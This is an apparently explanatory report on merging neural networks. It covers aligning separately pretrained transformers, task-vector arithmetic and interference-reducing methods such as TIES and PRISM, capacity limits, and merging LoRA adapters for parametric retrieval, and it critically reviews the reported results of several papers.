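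A list of numbers can be rotated by any angle, so a transformer has infinitely many equivalent arrangements. Reordering covers only finitely many of them, so it is unlikely to align two transformers well on its own. Verma and Elbayad tried it on five versions of BERT that had started from different random weights. Across the ten possible pairs, the average barrier was 4.31 when they averaged the attention weights directly. Matching the heads and the units inside them first lowered it to 3.71, a reduction of only about a seventh. Every layer adds to the same shared list, so the whole network has to use a single order for it, and every order they tried was worse than leaving the list alone. Even after matching, the average correlation between paired units was no higher than 0.3. When they fine-tuned the BERTs on eight language tasks, their method lowered the barrier on six and raised it on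 two.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added rotations and learned the alignment by gradient descent. They began with weight matching, averaged the two models, measured the average's loss on the original task, and adjusted the alignment to lower it. Adjusting the alignment changes what the average computes but not what the second model computes on its own. For small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 with plain averaging, 0.45 when the learned alignment could only reorder the shared list, and 0.00 when it could rotate the list. For two small versions of GPT-2 trained on a collection of books, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41.

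Theus and colleagues also aligned image transformers of different widths, whose shared lists held 256 and 512 numbers. One can place a short list inside a longer one and rotate the result without changing what the model computes. This gets around one obstacle to merging a central model with smaller, distilled copies. But the loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and they avoided a barrier only by weighting the mixture towards the larger one. Because such a mixture is mostly the larger model, it isn't strong evidence that the two merged.

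### Language models with billions of weights

The largest test so far comes from Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They used pairs of published models that had trained separately but had the same architecture, with up to about seven billion weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Rewrite the normalisation steps of both models so that rotations are possible.
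2. Use weight matching to find a first alignment, and fix the order of the heads and hidden units from then on.
3. Pick a random point on the line between the two models, build that mixture, and measure its loss on a batch of text.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotations, the scaling and the changes inside the heads so that this loss falls.
5. Repeat the last two steps tens of thousands of times.

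The main difference from Theus and colleagues' method is that both models learn a transformation, instead of one model adapting to the other. In principle this adds nothing. For example, rotating A by 30 degrees and B by 80 before averaging has the same result as rotating only B by 50, because the remaining 30-degree rotation of the average doesn't change its output. Li and Shen prove this in general. In practice, learning both transformations lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight pair from 0.27 to 0.18, probably because gradient descent finds a good solution more easily when it can transform both models. Without the changes inside the heads, the barrier was 0.37.

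A language model's loss on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, averaged over the text. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 13 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words. A barrier of 0.18 means that the perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 1.2 times that of the parents, and a barrier of 6.28 means that it is more than 500 times as high.

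| Pair of models | Training data | Barrier, plain average | Barrier, aligned | Perplexity of the two parents | Worst perplexity on the aligned line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | The Pile; the Pile without duplicates | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | The Pile; the Pile without duplicates | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | The Pile; the Pile without duplicates | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
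| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | FineWeb-Edu; the Pile | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | Not described | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

Li and Shen call the barrier for the 160-million-weight pair near zero, which seems generous for a merged model whose perplexity is 16% above one parent's and 28% above the other's. They call the barriers for the larger models small. This is fair for Pythia but not for OLMo, where the perplexity at the worst point is more than four times that of either parent.

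The results are similar for images. For ViT-L, a large image transformer, Li and Shen report that with alignment, accuracy on ImageNet never fell below 69.4% along the line between the two parents. Without alignment, it fell to about 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among a thousand classes. But the parents scored 85.8% and 83.0%, so the worst aligned mixture made roughly twice as many errors as either of them. The soups in the previous section gained a fraction of a point on the same test.

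It matters a great deal whether the two models in each pair had learned different things. The Pythia pairs differ only slightly in their data. One model trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and the other on the same collection with the duplicates removed, so the experiments come close to training the same model twice. Li and Shen don't say whether the two started from the same random weights. This probably isn't important, since the plain averages were useless and a shared random start had already failed to help Frankle and colleagues' larger networks.

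The Hugging Face pair is a closer test of whether models with different knowledge can merge. One model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on 350 billion tokens of the Pile. The pair's barrier is about three times that of the largest Pythia pair. This would be expected if different data made alignment harder, but a single pair can't establish that, especially since the architectures also differ. OLMo's barrier is much higher, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training may all contribute.

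These barriers may also understate the damage. Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection and measured the barrier on held-out articles from the same collection. For the largest Pythia pair, a mixture of 90% of one model and 10% of the other had a perplexity of 9.7, much better than the 13.2 and 13.0 of the two original models. Before alignment, the same mixture had been worse than both. It seems likely that the alignment partly adapted the mixture to Wikipedia, with the second model acting as an adjustable correction to the first that gradient descent tuned to one kind of text. Some of the improvement may be the benefit that Kiss and colleagues found near the ends of the line for image networks, but their gains were tiny.

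If so, the parents are the wrong baseline, because they had no such adaptation. Loss is 0.48 higher at the midpoint, where perplexity is 15.7, than at the mixture with a perplexity of 9.7. The reported barrier is 0.18. A fairer comparison would briefly fine-tune both parents on WikiText first.

### Whether the average keeps both models' knowledge

These results weaken the rule that only models with a shared ancestor can merge. In 2025, averages of separately pretrained language models still scored close to random on standard tests, whereas the averages of Li and Shen's aligned Pythia models produce sensible predictions. Alignment also takes negligible compute compared with pretraining on 300 billion tokens. The smaller models took between several hours and a day on one graphics card, and the largest took about a day on four.

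However, the two Pythia parents have very similar knowledge, so their average could predict text as well as they do without containing anything that only one of them had learned. Li and Shen ran a small check of other abilities, testing everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and school science (SciQ and the easy part of ARC), and the results for the models with one billion weights were poor.

| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Plain average | Aligned, one model transformed | Aligned, both transformed |
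|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (guessing gives 50) | 70.95 | 54.35 | 55.98 | 56.42 |
| SciQ (guessing gives 25) | 83.90 | 35.50 | 64.80 | 64.40 |
| ARC, easy questions (guessing gives about 25) | 56.73 | 29.08 | 36.57 | 37.16 |

The aligned average lost most of the original model's above-chance performance on PIQA and the ARC questions, and about a third of it on SciQ. The barrier was 0.42 with Theus and colleagues' method, which transforms only one model, and 0.23 with Li and Shen's, but the scores were almost the same. If averaging two models trained on nearly the same data loses this much of the knowledge they share, there is little reason to expect it to preserve knowledge found in only one of them.

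Li and Shen acknowledge the problem and suggest that training the alignment further might help, since they used only hundreds of millions of tokens and no examples of the tasks. It might, but if the alignment needs examples of every task the merged model should be able to do, the procedure starts to resemble ordinary training.

Knowledge that only one model has might be especially vulnerable to averaging. Suppose network A has a hidden unit with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, so that it adds 6x to the output for positive x. Network B never learned anything similar, and the unit that the alignment pairs with it has weights of zero. Averaging halves both of A's weights, to 1 and 1.5, so the unit adds only 1.5x, a quarter of its original contribution. If B's unit instead does some other job, the result is worse, because the averaged unit does neither job properly. Large networks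 spread what they learn over many units and can tolerate some weakening, so the loss need not be this severe. But alignment can't fix it, because B has no similar unit to align with A's.

A proper test would use two language models pretrained on deliberately different collections, for example one with medical texts but no legal ones and the other the reverse. Researchers would align the models on neutral text, merge them, and ask the merged model questions about both subjects, then compare its answers with those of each parent and of a single model trained on everything. The Hugging Face pair would already allow a rougher version, because the Pile contains a lot of program code and FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, but Li and Shen report only perplexity on WikiText. Nobody appears to have published such a test on separately pretrained language models, though the work is recent enough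 that one may exist or soon will.

A more basic obstacle to merging models of different origins is that Li and Shen's method needs two models with the same architecture and dimensions that split text into the same tokens. Models from competing companies usually differ in all of these. Theus and colleagues' work on networks of different widths partly removes the restriction on dimensions for small image networks. To combine other mismatched models, developers would have to use distillation.

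Evidence that merging can combine different skills exists only for models that share a base. *Model Merging* (2026) reports, for example, that a fine-tuned model that can write code and another that speaks Japanese can merge into a model that codes in Japanese.

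## Adding together what separate fine-tunes have learned

When specialists share a base model, subtracting the base from each one isolates what it learned. The result is the specialist's task vector. The courier company's base model is (4, 2), and the task vectors are (2, 0) for its hill specialist and (0, 3) for its stairs specialist. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) that developers could add and subtract such vectors to give a model skills or take them away. The general formula is

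merged model = θ₀ + λ × (α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + α_Kτ_K)

Here θ₀ is the base model, τ₁ to τ_K are the task vectors of K specialists, each α sets how much of one specialist goes into the merge, and λ scales the total change. If every α is 1 and λ is 1, the base receives every specialist's change in full. If λ is 1/K instead, the result is the plain average of the specialists, because each of them is θ₀ plus its own task vector. A negative α subtracts a specialist's change, which can be used to remove a behavior. A developer who wants a model to stop writing insults could fine-tune a copy on insults and subtract that copy's task vector from the base. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, call adding task vectors "learning by addition" and subtracting them "forgetting by negation".

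Adding the two courier vectors in full gives (6, 5), which suits a place that neither branch was trained on, a hilly district of apartment blocks without lifts. For a 10-kilometre trip with one parcel, the model predicts 65 minutes, which is right if hills and stairs slow a courier down independently. But it also predicts 65 minutes in the flat city, where the stairs specialist correctly predicts 45, because nothing in its input indicates which city the trip is in. A language model has a better chance of keeping skills separate, because training on maths may mostly change hidden units that respond to maths. Adding that change could then leave the model's handling of other text nearly the same.

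### Dilution and interference

Suppose a maths specialist raised one weight by 0.4 and a coding specialist left it unchanged. Averaging the two models raises it by only 0.2. This dilution gets worse with every specialist added, since an average of K specialists keeps only 1/K of what any one of them changed. It does the most harm to knowledge that only one specialist has, because a change that all of them made survives averaging in full. Song and Zheng mention research that uses this kind of forgetting deliberately, for instance to reduce bias.

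Adding the changes in full avoids dilution, but the changes can still conflict, which is called interference. If maths training raised a weight by 0.4 and coding training lowered it by 0.2, the sum is +0.2, which is half the change from maths training and in the wrong direction for coding. Averaging doesn't solve this, since the average is +0.1, also in the wrong direction for coding.

The sum of K task vectors is K times their average, so both merges move the base model in the same direction, but by different distances. If the task vectors all have length d and are at right angles to one another, then by Pythagoras's theorem the sum has length √K × d and the average has length d/√K. With twelve specialists, the sum takes the model about 3.5 times as far from the base as any one specialist went, and the average takes it about 0.29 times as far. The sum may take the model so far that it no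 longer works, while the average may leave it almost unchanged from the base.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure how much specialists disagree about a weight. Let x₁ to x_K be their changes to it and m the mean change. The total power is the mean of the squared changes, and the signal that survives averaging is m². The difference between them is the variance of the changes:

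(1/K) Σ xₖ² − m² = (1/K) Σ (xₖ − m)²

This follows because the right-hand side expands to (1/K) Σ xₖ² − 2m × (1/K) Σ xₖ + m². Since (1/K) Σ xₖ is m, the last two terms add up to −m². For changes of +0.4 and −0.2, the mean is 0.1, the total power is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10, and the power left after averaging is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance is therefore 0.09, so averaging removes 90% of the power.

Lee and colleagues call this variance interference, but it also includes dilution. If two specialists' changes are +0.4 and 0, the variance is 0.04, which is half of the total power, even though the changes don't conflict. Lee and colleagues therefore split the variance into a part that comes from opposite signs, which they call cancellation, and a remainder. With two specialists, the cancellation is the square of the smaller of the two opposing changes. It accounts for 0.04 of the 0.09 variance when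 the changes are +0.4 and −0.2, and is zero when they are +0.4 and 0.

### Methods for reducing interference

Many methods edit the task vectors to reduce conflict. The best known is probably TIES-Merging, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, keep only each specialist's largest changes, for example the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, decide whether the remaining changes point mostly up or mostly down, and set the ones that point the other way to zero.
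3. Average what is left, scale it, and add it to the base.

If one fine-tune changes a weight by +0.4 and the coding specialist changes it by −0.2, the winning direction is up. TIES drops the −0.2, which raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2. Losing the specialist's change to this weight does little harm if its skill is stored across many weights and only some of those changes are lost.

DARE drops a random share of each specialist's changes and scales up the rest. If it drops 90%, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten. DELLA also drops changes at random, but is more likely to drop small ones. Model Stock drops nothing and pulls the average back towards the base by an amount that depends on the typical angle θ between the task vectors. The merged model is t times the average plus (1 − t) times the base, where t = K cos θ / (1 + (K − 1) cos θ) and K is the number of specialists. If the task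 vectors are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the method returns the base unchanged.

More recent methods treat the change to a layer as a matrix and split it into directions, each with a strength. TSV-Merge keeps each specialist's strongest directions and adjusts them so that different specialists' directions are at right angles to each other. Iso-C takes the combined change and gives all its directions equal strength, so that one specialist's large change doesn't outweigh the others. Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weaker directions.

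### Merging whatever fine-tunes are available

Companies and hobbyists have published many fine-tuned models, and merging would be very useful if it could combine them into a better general model. Hitit and colleagues tested this with two base models from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each with three to eight billion weights. They collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, ranging from maths and coding models to one that evaluates offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. They used six methods to merge randomly chosen groups of two to ten fine-tunes, as well as all twelve, and measured average accuracy on sixteen standard benchmarks.

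Single fine-tunes usually scored lower than their base model on these general tests, by 1.1 points on average. Merged models did better, depending on the method.

| Method | 2 models merged | 6 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
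| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |

The figures are percentage points above or below the base model, averaged over the four base models. Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more models outperformed its base model. Adding Subspace Boosting made little difference to merges of all twelve models and badly damaged many merges of fewer models, so Hitit and colleagues credit task arithmetic with the gain. They conclude that task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the methods, is the only reliable one.

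The formula in their main text sets every α and λ to 1, which would add all the changes in full. But according to an appendix, their software divides by the sum of the α values by default, so "task arithmetic" here means the plain average. When they turned this setting off and added the changes, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. Because the final merge was an average, each of the twelve specialists contributed a twelfth of its change. Their task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, so the average lay near the base model.

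Such a diluted merge seems unlikely to contain much of what the specialists knew. Hitit and colleagues varied λ, which scales the specialists' changes, and accuracy stayed roughly the same between 0.1 and 1.9. In a merge of twelve, those values include 1/120 and about a sixth of each specialist's change. If the gain came from the specialists' particular knowledge, a larger share should have helped more. At λ = 10, where the merge includes 83% of each change, accuracy dropped sharply. The one-point gain looks more like the benefit of a model soup, in which averaging cancels the quirks of separate training runs.

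Hitit and colleagues also report that merges of all twelve fine-tunes beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Their own table casts doubt on this. It lists the "best" fine-tune of Qwen3 4B at 54.5, but also shows that 75% of the individual fine-tunes scored higher than that, and a quarter scored higher than the base model's 55.3. The other three base models have the same problem to different degrees. The merges therefore beat some weaker fine-tune, and may or may not have beaten the best one. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is safer, because no merge of four or more models beat even the understated reference score.

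In a smaller experiment, they merged three medical and three maths fine-tunes of each Qwen3 model. The merge of all six did about as well on each subject as the merge of that subject's three models. They interpret this as evidence that different subjects barely interfere when the specialists have distinct roles. But each specialist's share of the six-model merge is half its share of the three-model merge. If that makes little difference, either the skills are very robust to dilution or the merge of three had already lost most of them. Comparing the merges with the individual specialists would show which explanation is right.

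### Merges that break the model

A merge can also be much worse than the base model. Lee and colleagues merged two specialists that Alibaba had built from its Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, one for maths and one for coding. They shrank the longer task vector to the length of the shorter one, averaged the two, and halved the average, so each specialist contributed about a quarter of its change. They also merged only the blocks of hidden units and left the attention heads at their base values. The merged model still performed much worse than the base model.

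| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | HumanEval (coding) | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Maths specialist | 84.4 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Coding specialist | 81.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Plain merge | 22.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| TIES-Merging | 67.2 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
| Repaired merge (PRISM) | 81.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

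Including more of each specialist made the merged model worse. When Lee and colleagues applied the average without halving it, the merged model answered none of the school maths problems correctly, although both of its parents answered more than 80% of them correctly.

Their repair, PRISM, keeps only the changes that are large compared with the disagreement among the fine-tunes. For each layer, it computes a threshold by multiplying σ, the square root of the average variance, by √(2 ln n), where n is the number of weights merged in that layer. The factor √(2 ln n) is about six for a hundred million weights. PRISM then deletes every average change smaller than the threshold and shrinks the rest by the threshold. If σ is 0.01, the threshold is about 0.06, so a change of 0.05 disappears and a change of 0.07 becomes 0.01. This would delete almost every change, so PRISM lowers the threshold until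 at least 0.1% of the weights in each matrix keep a change.

The repaired merge scores 81.4 on GSM8K, close to both specialists, but the base model scores 82.8. On MATH, where the maths specialist had gained the most, the repaired merge scores 30.2, against 53.6 for that specialist and 38.2 for the base. It also falls below the base on both coding tests in the table. PRISM's change is only 2.2% as long as the plain average's, so the repair seems to work by undoing nearly all of the merge.

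There is slight evidence that something useful survives. On a second coding evaluation with a different prompt, the repaired merge solved 65.9% of HumanEval, compared with 62.8% for the base model and 62.2% for a plain average shrunk to the same length. The difference is about five problems out of 164, which could be luck.

Lee and colleagues compared 22 merges of specialists from four model families. Seven ended up far below the base model, and the other fifteen did no worse than about a point below it. To predict the outcome in advance, they computed a score, c × √(V/K), where K is the number of specialists, V is the average variance of their changes, and c is the factor that multiplies the averaged change, usually set to 1/K. If each specialist's change is a shared signal plus independent noise of variance V, this score is the standard deviation of the noise in the merge. They chose a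 threshold using nine of the merges, then predicted the outcomes of the other thirteen and one additional merge before testing them. Twelve of the fourteen predictions were correct, and both errors were collapses that the score had missed. Always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times.

Simpler measures separated the outcomes better. Total power, which ignores whether the specialists agree, and the surviving signal, the part on which they agree, each distinguished all seven collapses from all fifteen harmless merges. Measures of sign conflict, which TIES tries to resolve, were misleading, since several collapsed merges had less conflict than many harmless ones. The collapses therefore seem to come mainly from changes that are too large, and conflict may matter less than the literature on interference suggests.

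In one of the missed collapses, Lee and colleagues merged the coding specialist with its instruction-tuned version, which had nearly the same changes. There was almost nothing to cancel, so the merge was roughly the base model plus half of the coding specialist's change. It averaged 39.3% on six tasks where the base scored 68.1%. A model halfway between a working base model and its working descendant can apparently be useless if the descendant has trained far enough. Leaving the attention heads at their base values may also have contributed to the collapse, since the specialist learned its changes to attention and hidden units together.

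The merges that Lee and colleagues call harmless aren't necessarily useful. By default, they average K specialists and then multiply by 1/K, which keeps about 1/K² of each specialist's change from the base, or 1/64 for eight specialists. So it isn't surprising that their merge of eight scored 68.0% against the base's 68.1%. Some harmless merges did improve on the base. A merge of two Llama 3.1 models, one distilled for reasoning and one trained to follow instructions, scored 62.6% against the base's 59.3%.

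They also tested what happens as specialists learn more. They took a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and continued pretraining one copy on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model scored 55.4%, close to the base model's 56.1%. They then trained both copies on about another billion tokens with steps five times as large. Both specialists got better at predicting their own kind of text, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 for the Japanese one and from 7.2 to 7.0 for the biomedical one, but the merged model's score fell to 35.8%.

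This is a problem for the central-model claim, because the specialists most worth absorbing are those that have learned the most. With the smaller steps, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, and Lee and colleagues extrapolate that it would cross the danger threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens per fine-tune. A copy that spent months on a demanding job might well learn from more than that, though nobody knows how large a change such learning would need. The obvious remedy is to merge often, before the copies drift apart, as in federated averaging.

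### Whether one model has room for many skills

A merge may also fail because one network can't hold everything the separate models learned. Each attention head passes its input through a bottleneck, which limits the rank of its weight matrices (the number of independent directions they can use). Twenty models fine-tuned for different tasks may together use more directions than a head of normal width can hold.

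Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, tested whether extra width helps. Their method, SLOA, merges a transformer one component at a time, from input to output. It needs a few hundred unlabelled examples for each task. At each component, it runs these examples through the part it has already merged, then calculates the new weights that best reproduce what each specialist's component did with the same examples. The new component can therefore partly correct errors introduced by merging earlier components.

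SLOA also merges the product of the query and key weights instead of merging them separately. For example, two heads can have the same product of 24, one as 6 × 4 and the other as 12 × 2, but averaging their weights separately gives 9 × 3, or 27. SLOA can then split the merged product into two matrices of any width, even wider than the originals.

Maurya and colleagues merged copies of a CLIP image model that separate groups of images had turned into specialists, one for each classification task.

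| Average accuracy (%) | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 90.4 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Plain average | 66.3 | 65.4 | 61.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| SLOA, original width | 84.9 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| SLOA, double width | 85.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 |

Doubling the width of the attention heads helped more as the number of tasks grew, which fits the idea that capacity is a limit. But with twenty tasks the gain was only one point, and the merged model was still almost nine points behind the specialists. The order in which SLOA merges components mattered much more. In Maurya and colleagues' ablations, most of the improvement over other methods came from correcting earlier errors during merging.

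Their test on language models is much better evidence than the results above that merging can pool skills, because the base model could do almost none of the tasks. They merged three specialists built from Llama 2, an older model with seven billion weights. Each specialist was trained as an adapter, a small set of added weights, which they combined with the base model before merging.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (coding) | IFEval (following instructions) |
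|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.3 | 0.0 | 20.9 |
| Maths specialist | 65.5 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Coding specialist | 9.7 | 32.9 | 27.0 |
| Instruction specialist | 12.6 | 1.2 | 66.2 |
| Plain average | 40.1 | 18.3 | 40.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 59.0 | 15.9 | 42.7 |
| SLOA, triple width | 59.5 | 27.4 | 60.6 |

The plain average was much better than the base at everything but much worse than each specialist at its own subject, which shows dilution. Task arithmetic, which used a larger share of each change, recovered most of the maths but lost some of the coding. SLOA kept between 83% and 90% of each specialist's gain over the base in a single model, so it absorbed their skills with some loss. The extra width applied to only one part of each attention head, and without it the scores were at most three points lower.

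SLOA fits each merged component to the specialists' behaviour on examples of their own tasks, so it is partly layer-by-layer distillation. A central AI that merged its specialists this way would need representative examples of everything they had learned. A few hundred may be enough for school maths, but months of varied work would presumably need many more.

Song and Zheng report that larger models seem to merge better than small ones. They suggest that a model with many spare weights may let different changes coexist without overlapping, or that its internal representations may be more modular. Neither explanation has a formal theory behind it. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), another group led by Prateek Yadav studied merging in models from Google's PaLM family with up to 64 billion weights.

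The newer experiments on open models don't show a clear effect of size. In Hitit and colleagues' study, merging twelve Llama fine-tunes gained 1.56 points for the model with eight billion weights and 0.89 for the one with three billion. For Qwen3, the larger model gained slightly less than the smaller one, 0.74 points against 0.88. When Lee and colleagues merged a maths and a coding specialist, their models lost about 19 points at both 1.5 and 7 billion weights. All these models are much smaller than the largest current ones, so the effect of size remains an open question.

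How many skills fit in one model may also depend on how each skill is stored. The Localize-and-Stitch method finds the roughly 1% of weights that are essential to each task and copies only those changes into the base model. If the essential weights of different tasks were unrelated, two tasks would share only about a hundredth of them, so adding their changes in full would cause little conflict. It would also avoid dilution, since a change made by only one specialist doesn't need averaging. The method should work best for narrow skills, because broad knowledge from billions of tokens of reading probably isn't confined to 1% of the weights.

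### Merging in production

Developers who plan a merge can choose the specialist models, train them briefly and give each a distinct role. *MergeBench* (He and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for planned merges. Its five published specialists for one small Llama model cover instruction following, maths, coding, safety and languages other than English. Hitit and colleagues included these five among their twelve fine-tunes of that model.

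Companies also merge specialist models to make products they sell. Lee and colleagues cite Command A (2025) as an example, a model from Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. According to Hitit and colleagues, both *MergeBench* and Cohere's report found that a merged model can retain much of each specialist's performance in its subject but doesn't surpass it.

Merging is a good choice for a company that wants one model to serve all its customers, even if the merged model falls slightly short of each specialist. Separate teams can train and improve the specialists in parallel, and the merge takes almost no compute. The shortfall would matter more for a central AI that is supposed to know everything its copies learned, because the losses could compound if it sent out new copies and merged them again. A developer can recover some of the loss by training the merged model further.

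Hitit and colleagues also cite the Granite embedding models, which IBM makes for searching documents. IBM merged models that had been trained on different objectives and used the result as a teacher for distillation, so the merged model was only an intermediate step.

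## Merging adapters and keeping expert modules apart

The three Llama 2 specialists that Maurya and colleagues merged began as adapters, which developers train while the base model stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If a layer's input and output are each lists of 4,096 numbers, its weight matrix W has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A, which together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in W. The product BA has the same shape as W, so a developer can add it to W permanently or keep it separate and swap adapters in and out.

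Each row of A responds to one pattern in the input, and the matching column of B sets what the layer adds to its output when that pattern appears. A rank-16 adapter has only 16 such pairs, which seems to protect the base model's existing knowledge. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, trained adapters on single documents and tested the models on maths, coding, instruction following and general knowledge. The scores stayed at the base model's level at every rank they tried, whereas training all the weights on a document severely reduced them.

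### Averaging the factors or adding the products

The two obvious ways to merge adapters give different results. Suppose two rank-1 adapters act on a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first reads input 1 with weight 2 and writes to output 1 with weight 3, so it adds 6 times input 1 to output 1. The second reads input 2 with weight 1 and writes to output 2 with weight 4. One can multiply each adapter's B and A matrices and add the products, or average the A matrices and the B matrices separately and multiply the averages.

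| Link | First adapter | Second adapter | Products added | A and B averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last two rows of the final column are links that neither adapter learned. They come from the cross terms in the multiplication:

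½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

In the term B₂A₁, a pattern that the first adapter learned to detect triggers a response that the second adapter learned for something else. The two useful terms also shrink to a quarter of their size. Averaging the factors can even cancel two adapters that learned exactly the same thing, as it did with the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) in the courier model. Adding or averaging the products avoids these problems.

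Adding products increases the rank. Each adapter in the example has rank 1, but their sum has rank 2, and the sum of K adapters of rank r can have a rank as high as K × r. Placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices, a method called concatenation, stores the sum exactly. Ten rank-16 adapters then become one rank-160 adapter with 1.3 million weights. The higher rank doesn't matter if the developer adds the result to W, which can have a rank of up to 4,096, but it does if the merged adapter has to stay small. The best rank-1 approximation of the sum in the table keeps the link of strength 6 and deletes the link of strength 4, which was everything the second adapter had learned.

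### Turning documents into adapters

The specialists in the previous section had learned skills, such as maths or coding, that the base model often partly had already. Facts are a cleaner test of whether merging pools knowledge, because a model can't work out a fact like a stranger's phone number.

A single adapter can store new facts. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on a made-up phone book. Higher ranks memorised more entries, but at every rank accuracy fell beyond some limit. Filling an adapter also takes a lot of training. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026), measured capacity after 16,000 training steps was 14% to 34% lower than after longer runs.

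Companies have a practical reason to want facts in adapters. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to a question and puts their text in the prompt. The model then has to process all that text again for every question. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed replacing the text with adapters. Their method works as follows:

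1. Have the language model rewrite each document once and write three questions and answers about it.
2. Train a separate rank-2 adapter on this material for each document.
3. When a user asks a question, search for the three most relevant documents.
4. Add the products of their three adapters to the base model's weights, and have the model answer without seeing any of the text.

They tested this on questions about Wikipedia articles. The results below are for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

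| F1 score (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of three documents in the prompt | 33.7 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| Three merged adapters | 39.3 | 35.6 | 24.1 | 45.4 |
| Both | 42.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 | 47.3 |

The merged adapters did better than the text on all four tests, the first two of which consist of questions that require information from several articles. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that merging combines separately learned facts. But with a Llama model of one billion weights, the text did better on two of the four tests.

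One of several reasons not to take these results at face value is that Su and colleagues' main table has no row for the base model answering without documents. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *FCPRAG* and included one. Their Llama 3 model with eight billion weights scored 36.4% on PopQA with no documents, 38.0% with the documents as text and 39.1% with merged adapters. On ComplexWebQuestions, the scores were 39.9%, 41.3% and 43.1%. The adapters added only about three points to the score without documents, and their lead over the text shrank from eight and ten points to one or two. The model was probably trained on most of Wikipedia, so these tests partly measure whether an adapter helps the model recall something it had already learned.

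Some of the benefit may not come from the documents. Su and colleagues also trained an adapter on 600 questions from the tests' training sets and used it as the starting point for every document adapter. This raised the score on HotpotQA from 35.6% to 45.0% and on ComplexWebQuestions from 45.4% to 55.9%. Those 600 questions didn't come from the test set, so they presumably helped by teaching the model what kind of answer the test expects. All three merged adapters include this change, and a shared change survives merging much better than a fact stored in only one adapter. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) tries to separate the task from the knowledge by training one shared task adapter, then a knowledge adapter for each document on top of it. The merge then includes the task adapter once instead of once per document.

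### Merging facts the base model lacks

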